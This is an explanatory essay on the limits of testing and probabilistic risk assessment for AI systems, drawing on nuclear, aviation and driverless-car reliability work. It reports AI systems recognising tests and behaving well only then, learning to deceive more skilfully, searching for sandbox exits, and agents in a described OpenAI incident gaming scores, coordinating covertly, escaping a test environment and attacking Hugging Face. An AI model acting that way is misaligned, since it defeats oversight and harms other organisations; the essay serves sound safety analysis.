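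Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. With 300 trials of each, the company can show that each of the agent's three safeguards fails at most once in 100 times. Showing directly that all three fail together at most once in a million times would take 3 million trials. But the 900 separate trials support the one-in-a-million figure only if the safeguards fail independently.

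### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing falls far short of confirming the failure rates that regulators require of aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one in a billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so the first failure would take over a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

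AI developers can run far more copies than that, and a million copies would reduce the wait to just over a year. Butler and Finelli also calculated that engineers could test a system in 1.3 years if it receives only one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second. But someone has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults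 each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound uses only the test results. In a Bayesian calculation, the company starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, based on what it already knows, and updates these probabilities after the test. Suppose it thinks a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions, once in 100,000 or once in 10 million, and considers all three equally likely. After 10,000 questions without a dangerous answer, it can practically rule out the first rate. The other two rates differ by a factor of 100, but the test has hardly helped to distinguish them, since their probabilities are 48% and 52%.

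Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with almost no prior opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer puts the probability of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer therefore gives it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

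For an observer with a prior opinion, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. The numbers a and b describe the opinion, roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior belief would give a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after a clean test of 1,000 hours. In one of their examples (a = 0.11 and b = 837.2), the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior opinion.

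The company therefore needs good reasons for its prior opinion, such as past success with the same development method. If someone starts with no opinion about the method and sees n successes in n products, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the next product is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful when an AI developer releases a more capable model.

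Good design can give stronger reasons than testing to expect a low failure rate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They criticise AI developers' safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for relying too heavily on not finding problems just before release. But AI developers understand their models much less well than engineers understand engines, so even a careful development process is weaker evidence of a very low failure rate for AI.

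Some industries have responded by limiting the reliability anyone can claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which analysts may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs a lower failure rate, its designers have to add a separate safeguard. Supporting even the 1-in-10,000 rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, so testing can't practically support a much lower one. An AI regulator could similarly limit the reliability a developer may claim for any one learned safeguard.

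Other standards are less consistent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the electronic safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, while accepting that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. The aviation software guidance of the early 1990s set no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could verify one. It relied instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient for such a demanding requirement.

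### Whether test results apply to real use

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the test inputs come from the operational profile, the system stays the same, and testers recognise every failure. All three conditions are hard to meet for a general-purpose model.

A company can't sample from an operational profile that it doesn't know. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a model can do depends on its instructions, the tools connected to it and the systems around it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse it. Suppose 1% of a company's test inputs are tasks for an AI agent, but in real use the share is 20%. The model fails on one agent task in 200 and never on anything else. In 10,000 tests, it gets 100 agent tasks and has a 61% chance of passing them all. If it does, the company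 would report a failure probability of at most 0.0003, but the true figure in use is 0.001.

After a change to the model or its instructions, earlier trials still count only if there is good reason to believe the change didn't make the relevant failures more likely. A developer who updates a model every month and wants to show a failure rate below one in a million from tests alone would need 3 million new trials a month.

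Testers also miss failures. If they recognise only one in ten, the bound is ten times as high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. One model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled responses, but in 170 of those it did so only after the first word or word fragment. A tester who checked only that first word or fragment would have missed 44% of the leaks. Testers may also need specialist knowledge to tell whether dangerous scientific advice would work.

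### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make even a large and realistic-looking test misleading. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% could reveal a failure, so 30,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000 unrecognised ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test that gives it an opportunity to do serious harm, adding more of these tests won't help.

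The company could correct the bound if it knew how many tests the model recognises, but this is hard to measure. The model's written reasoning may include a remark that a situation looks like a test, but the model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Counting such remarks will therefore tend to underestimate how many tests it recognises. The model might also behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, in which case the original bound still holds.

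One solution is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method, developed at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model responds in a representative sample of conversations from actual use. The researchers look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each will occur after release. They argue that real conversations avoid most of the clues that would reveal a test. After release, they can measure the same rates again to check their predictions, which few other methods in this field allow.

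*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method still can't detect very rare failures. If a model completes a million simulated conversations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is three in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that would allow 3,000 failures daily. The sample also reflects how people used earlier models, and they may use a more capable one differently.

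### Making rare failures easier to observe

A developer can learn more from each trial by making failures more common and then correcting for this. In importance sampling, the developer samples from a modified model that fails more often and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that creates an unsafe model by altering the original's internal activity. With 500 samples, this method could estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt when it was around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful responses on average.

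Suppose half of the unsafe model's 500 responses are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if the original model also fails in a way that the unsafe model hardly ever does, the sample will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. If such a failure does appear in the sample, its weight may be large enough to dominate the estimate.

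Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst responses, and search near them for prompts with even worse ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts after three stages cause the failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They tested 12 models for extremely long responses, and ten of those models for repetitive responses as well. They needed as few as 200 trials.

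Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure that converts random numbers into text. Their results varied a lot with the language model used for this conversion, and they say the results don't estimate how often the failures happen in actual use. A developer can use the results to compare two models on the same prompts, but not as a deployed system's failure rate in an event tree.

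### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A model's responses vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if someone sends it again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt its elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred or thousand prompts and extrapolate from these measurements to predict the highest value among a much larger number.

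The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for n prompts is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

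Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line has a = −4.605 and b = −13.816. The score then rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Highest score expected | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% |

In the test, even the worst prompt almost always gets a safe answer, but among a million prompts, the developer should expect one that gets a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

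Prompts that are each unlikely to elicit a harmful response can also make one likely when there are many of them. If n people each send one prompt, and prompt i has probability pᵢ of eliciting a harmful response, the probability of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million probability, this is about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk, and it is the closest of their measures to what a PRA needs.

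To test the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the results for 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. These are the typical errors, converted from their logarithmic scale:

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
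|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the typical error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 5 percentage points on average.

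These forecasts assume that the straight line continues far into the tail, meaning the rare prompts with the highest scores, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in real use would mean extrapolating over six. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

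Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for each of 11 models, and all 11 forecasts were too low. These results were worse than those Jones and colleagues found, perhaps because real prompts are more varied than those a language model writes from one set of instructions. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the line does not account for it.

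Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In the password game, this reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they left out a rule that discouraged this, the forecast error still fell, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers who use this training therefore need to check the model's actual risk with separate tests.

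### Driverless cars as a favourable case

Operating records are much more informative for driverless cars. A company knows how many miles its cars have driven, serious crashes are hard to miss, and there are statistics on human drivers for comparison. Here is an invented fleet that has driven 100 million miles. The human rates are also invented, except that the one for fatal crashes is close to the death rate on American roads:

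| Crash | Number | Rate per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 100 | 1 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 3 |
| Serious injury | 4 | 0.04 | 0.011 to 0.102 | 0.2 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.012 |

The company can be confident that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, and it knows the injury rate to within about 20%. Its cars also have fewer serious crashes, but the human rate could be anywhere from twice to 18 times as high. The record still does not rule out a death rate two and a half times that of human drivers.

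To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, the company would need 250 million miles without a fatal crash. If the cars had half the human rate, they would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. A longer record with a few fatal crashes could also show that the cars' rate is lower, but the company will probably have changed the software many times by then.

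The company could try to use injury crashes, which are more common than fatal ones, to estimate deaths. This works only if the same share of injury crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that prevents most low-speed collisions but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have a low injury rate and a high death rate. The comparison also has to use similar roads and weather, since a fleet that avoids motorways and snow faces different dangers from the average driver.

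A general-purpose AI model has no unit of exposure as useful as a mile of driving, because one conversation may be about a poem while in another the model controls a company's computers. To support a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, a developer would need a record of 30,000 years of operation without one. Even 1,000 companies running comparable systems would take 30 years to collect that record, and they would have to keep using the same model throughout.

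## Failure modes missing from the risk model

Even if a company knew the exact failure rate of every safeguard, its calculated top-level risk frequency could still be far too low. The figure is a sum over the accident chains that the analyst listed, so any omitted chain counts as zero. In the earlier example, the company calculated a frequency of one harmful action by the AI agent in 10,000 years, but the true frequency was twice as high because the company had not yet realised that harmful code from a website could also cause such an action.

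Completeness is the degree to which a risk model contains every important way harm could occur. The uncertainty range around a frequency doesn't measure completeness, because Monte Carlo sampling varies only the inputs in the model. A missing accident chain can only make the total frequency too low, whereas an error in an input can make it too high or too low.

### What nuclear assessments left out

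In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that controlled safety equipment. Siu and colleagues note that the final version of WASH-1400, published later that year, contained only a cursory analysis of the fire. Industry studies of two other plants later included detailed fire models. Shutdown risk was another gap. A French study found that in some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent when a reactor was shut down or at low power as at full power, so an assessment that covered only full power could miss about half of the total core damage frequency.

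Three Mile Island is a better case for PRA, because WASH-1400 had warned of small coolant leaks and human error. But the study had modeled two other plants, from different manufacturers. It covered this general kind of accident but not the particular sequence at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. A fault tree entry for "human error" doesn't identify which error to prevent.

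At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut off the power for cooling and three reactors melted down. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues write in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (2026) that Japanese regulation relied on fixed assumptions that did not account for severe but improbable natural hazards, and that Japan had been reluctant to make PRA mandatory. But people had thought of the hazard, and the plant's owner postponed adding tsunami defences when it had opportunities to do so in 2008.

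Critics complained afterwards that PRAs had not predicted the accident. One reply is that a PRA lists possible accidents and doesn't forecast which will happen next, but this is a good defence only if the PRA had listed the accident.

An assessment can also leave out a kind of harm. Zheng and colleagues point out that Fukushima's radiation had limited direct effects on health, but contamination and the long relocation of residents did enormous economic and social damage. The American health objectives of 1986 cover deaths from accidents and cancer, so a plant could meet them and still cause a disaster like Fukushima.

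### Observed and calculated accident rates

If PRAs leave out important accidents, reactors should damage their cores more often than the calculations predict. To find the observed rate, an analyst divides the number of accidents by the years that reactors have operated. Siu and colleagues collected several such estimates, which differ mainly in what counts as an accident:

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
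|---|---|---|
| Core damage in any reactor that ever supplied a grid, including early prototypes | 11 | 1,300 |
| The same, without the questionable cases | 6 | 2,600 |
| Only accidents at the top level of the international severity scale | 4 | 3,600 |
| Accidents at the top three levels, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 5,000 |
| Core damage in American light water reactors, the usual commercial type | 1 | 3,800 |

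Recent PRAs of 61 American reactors gave an average estimate of one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, with individual plants ranging from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. The observed rates are 4 to 15 times this average.

The American record alone is weak evidence of a problem. At one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 years that American reactors had operated, so Three Mile Island could have been bad luck. The worldwide record is harder to attribute to luck. The second row of the table covers 15,400 reactor-years, in which we would expect 0.8 accidents at the American average. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, there were four, and the chance of four or more is below 1%.

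Siu and colleagues reject the comparison. Dividing accidents by years assumes that all reactors are identical and unchanging, and that their accidents are independent. But the calculated core damage frequencies of American boiling water reactors alone differ by a factor of 20, operators modified many plants after Three Mile Island, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues still think a large gap between the two kinds of estimate is a good reason for analysts to re-examine their models.

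This objection is partly right. The PRAs describe American plants as they were in the 2000s and 2010s, so they are of little use for judging the risk at Chernobyl. But an analyst could account for differences between plants by adding up each plant's own CDF over the years it ran and comparing the sum with the number of accidents. This would require a PRA of every plant as it was at the time, and none exists for many of the plants that had accidents. The modifications are also a weaker defence than they seem, because operators fix the causes of past accidents, while the accident chains missing from a PRA usually haven't happened yet.

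If the calculated totals really are too low, the models are probably missing accident chains or ways in which failures depend on each other. The failure rates of individual parts are a less likely cause. The NRC compared the rates that PRAs used for selected components with operating experience and found that they generally agreed. Early analysts had even overestimated how often some initiating events occur.

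### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a developer's analysts calculate a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe this year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

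P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe this year if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. This is 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. With the same two figures of 1%, here is how the full probability depends on the calculated one:

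| Calculated probability | Full probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The possibility that a risk analysis is wrong hardly matters when the calculated risk is high, but it limits how low a risk anyone can claim. Some nuclear estimates are low enough to be affected. According to Zheng and colleagues, Japanese utilities put the risk of core damage from particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, between one in 10 million and one in 10 billion per reactor-year. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that such an analysis is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of core damage each year if it is, the risk is at least one in a million per year.

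Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways for an analysis to fail. The theory behind it may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as a risk model does when it omits an accident chain. American scientists ignored the reactions of one form of lithium when they predicted that a 1954 nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, such as the mix-up of imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

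Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often analyses fail. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which put the chance of one Earth-destroying disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

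After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth and stars having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that a disaster is likely.

### Are the extra figures just guesses?

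Both 1% figures in the example are guesses, and Ord and colleagues concede that the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong is especially hard to estimate. If the chance of error is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the second term could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 100, so the developer can't conclude from the formula that the true risk is one in 10,000.

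But a developer who uses the calculated one in a million as it stands is also guessing, because they are assuming that the second term, the probability that the analysis is wrong and a catastrophe occurs, is much smaller than one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe in that case would have to be much less than one in 10,000. The developer should have to justify that assumption. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, for both AI and the Space Shuttle Challenger, that rough probabilities from experts are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

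Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider, complained that he could apply a one in 1,000 chance of error "to everything". Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports Ord's reply that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, because people can repair the damage from others. The issue arises because no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability as small as Mangano's own estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the collider.

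Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. AI is a harder case, because researchers have described plausible routes to catastrophe. An analysis of the risks of not deploying can also be wrong, so a developer should allow for error in both analyses.

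The second term shrinks if another analysis independently reaches the same conclusion. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance when both are wrong, the full probability falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. But two teams that start from the same list of hazards will tend to miss the same ones, so the second analysis lowers the probability much less.

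### Failures that someone searches for

Listing every failure mode is harder for learned systems. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts can't clearly specify the failure modes of the most advanced AI in advance, and some of these failures involve no broken part.

An AI system can also gain abilities after the assessment, for example by acquiring passwords and information while it works, so an event tree drawn at the start of a long task may be out of date before the task ends. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that each new ability should trigger a reassessment of what the system can do and whether its task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

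The biggest difference between an AI agent and a pump or valve is that the agent may be looking for the failure. Suppose a test environment has 1,000 possible exits, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being open. A program that reaches one exit by accident has a 0.1% chance of escaping, while an agent that tries all 1,000 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one open. If it then tells other agents which exit is open, they can escape too.

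A failure of this kind has no fixed random rate. Its probability depends on how hard the attacker or the AI system searches and what information it already has. An analyst can estimate the probability for an attacker with particular skills and a limited number of attempts, but that estimate will be too low for a stronger attacker.

A repair also reduces risk less when an attacker is searching for weaknesses. If three equally frequent accident chains cause harm at random, closing one reduces the total frequency of harm by a third. An attacker who knows all three will use another, so the risk from that attacker may hardly fall until the company has closed them all.

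Training can make failures harder to find. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an opinion essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it is needed. A model trained to pass tests for deception may learn to deceive more skilfully instead of becoming honest. The evident failure then becomes hidden and is missing from the data that analysts use to build their risk model.

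### What could an assessment have listed before the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, without all the safeguards it uses in its products. The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam's summary of the findings, *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against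 Hugging Face. At first, the agents were only trying to get around the test's scoring system.

Two months earlier, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Together with OpenAI's own records, this gives a good idea of what an analyst could have known by the end of June:

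| Part of the incident | What was already known |
|---|---|
| Agents cheat on a test | Researchers had seen AI systems do this for a decade |
| Agents escape from the test environment | Agents had done this before, including at OpenAI |
| Some tasks may be impossible | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Separate agents cooperate | Agents had been leaving each other notes since May |
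| Supporting software has an unknown security flaw | This type of failure was familiar, but not the particular flaws |

An analyst could therefore have listed "agents escape from a test and attack another company" without knowing how they would do it. The combination of causes was harder to foresee. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents reinforced one another. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that aren't apparent when each weakness is assessed separately. An assessor who rated these weaknesses one at a time might have considered them all minor.

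Hindsight makes such a list look easier to write than it was, but OpenAI also had direct warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. As with the tsunami at Fukushima, some people knew about the hazard, but this didn't lead to enough action in time, and a longer list of hazards would not have solved that problem.

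Estimating the hazard's frequency would also have been much harder than listing it. After the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. An estimate based on the public product could therefore have been far too low for the internal tests.

### Protection against unlisted failures

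The simplest precaution is a safety margin, such as requiring the calculated risk to be ten times lower than the company's limit. This helps if an input is wrong by less than a factor of ten, but it does little about a missing accident chain. In the example from Ord and colleagues' formula, reducing the calculated risk from one in a million to one in 10 million leaves the full probability at about one in 10,000. Physical margins can work better. For example, giving an agent access to far less money or data than it could safely handle limits the damage from accidents nobody foresaw.

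Incident and near-miss data can reveal failure modes missing from the model, as the Browns Ferry fire did for reactors, and can help estimate how many are still missing. Under a statistical rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 20 of them are each the only one of their kind, there is about a 10% chance that the next will be of a new kind. The rule assumes that new incidents arise in the same way as old ones, and it can't predict how harmful the next one will be.

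METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Incident data are currently patchy. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, and quotes a member of Congress who notes that companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

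Monitoring can catch a failure that no one listed if it causes recognisable behaviour. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so this is a favourable test of the method. An AI monitor may also be too easily persuaded by the reasoning it reads. METR's chief scientist said that the models his team used to analyse the incident were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they don't have to understand the cause before pausing it.

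In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the early harm but, like testing, is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a first stage of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Staged release also can't prevent accidents involving unreleased models. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

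Other defences work without a list of causes. A reactor's containment building holds back radioactive material whatever damaged the core, and a company can similarly isolate an AI system, restrict what it can reach and keep a way to shut it down. But these defences have their own failure modes. A molten core may break through the containment, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had provided for installing software. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls for each security objective and warns against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

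## Failures that are not independent

Overlapping controls protect against an unforeseen failure only if they don't all fail together. In a common-cause failure, such as the Browns Ferry fire, one cause disables several safeguards.

PRA doesn't require failures to be independent, and reactor analysts have long modeled common causes. If they know the cause, such as a power supply that both of a motor's switches need, they put it in the fault tree. For causes that are unknown or too numerous to draw, they add a term estimated from past failures. It is uncertain whether these models and their data apply to AI.

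### The beta factor

The simplest such term uses the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If each of three components fails with probability p, and β is the beta factor, the probability that all three fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that three separate failures coincide. For the AI agent, p is 0.01 and there are 100 harmful attempts a year. If 10% of failures disable all three safeguards, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million. Harm then occurs about 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The original calculation gave once in 10,000 years, so the frequency is a thousand times higher, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

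| Beta factor | Harmful actions per year | If each safeguard fails a tenth as often | If the company adds a fourth safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Even if only one failure in 10,000 is shared, the frequency of harm doubles. Shared failures also change what the company should spend money on. A fourth safeguard reduces harm a hundredfold if all the safeguards fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if the beta factor is 1% or more and the same causes disable it too.

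Engineers developed the beta factor for similar components, such as two pumps of the same make, and estimate it from records of such components failing together. A model's refusal, an automatic filter and a human reviewer are not similar, and nobody has comparable records for them, so the 10% is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard. If 10% of failures disable the model and the filter but leave the reviewer unaffected, harm occurs about 0.001 times a year, which is ten times the original figure rather than a thousand times.

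### Programs written separately

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. They were testing a method that engineers hoped would avoid shared software failures, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, recount that 27 students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

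Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown in theory why this happens: some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. But on a hard input both fail a quarter of the time, so they fail together on 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as often. The teams need no contact for this to happen. In general, as Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*,

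P(both fail) = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)),

where a(x) and b(x) are the two programs' probabilities of failing on input x. The first term is what independence predicts. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both programs. If an attacker sends only hard inputs, both programs will fail a quarter of the time.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

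This comparison understates the overlap, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the 115. The 13 Pascal programs would have had about three shared failures if they failed independently, but they had 419. The voting results imply that 18 programs, across all three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs. Two independent programs with 419 failures each in a million inputs would fail together 0.18 times on average. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

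Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. But most of that reduction came from outvoting the one very poor program. About 31% of trios contained at least two of the 18 programs with the shared fault, so they failed on all 419 inputs.

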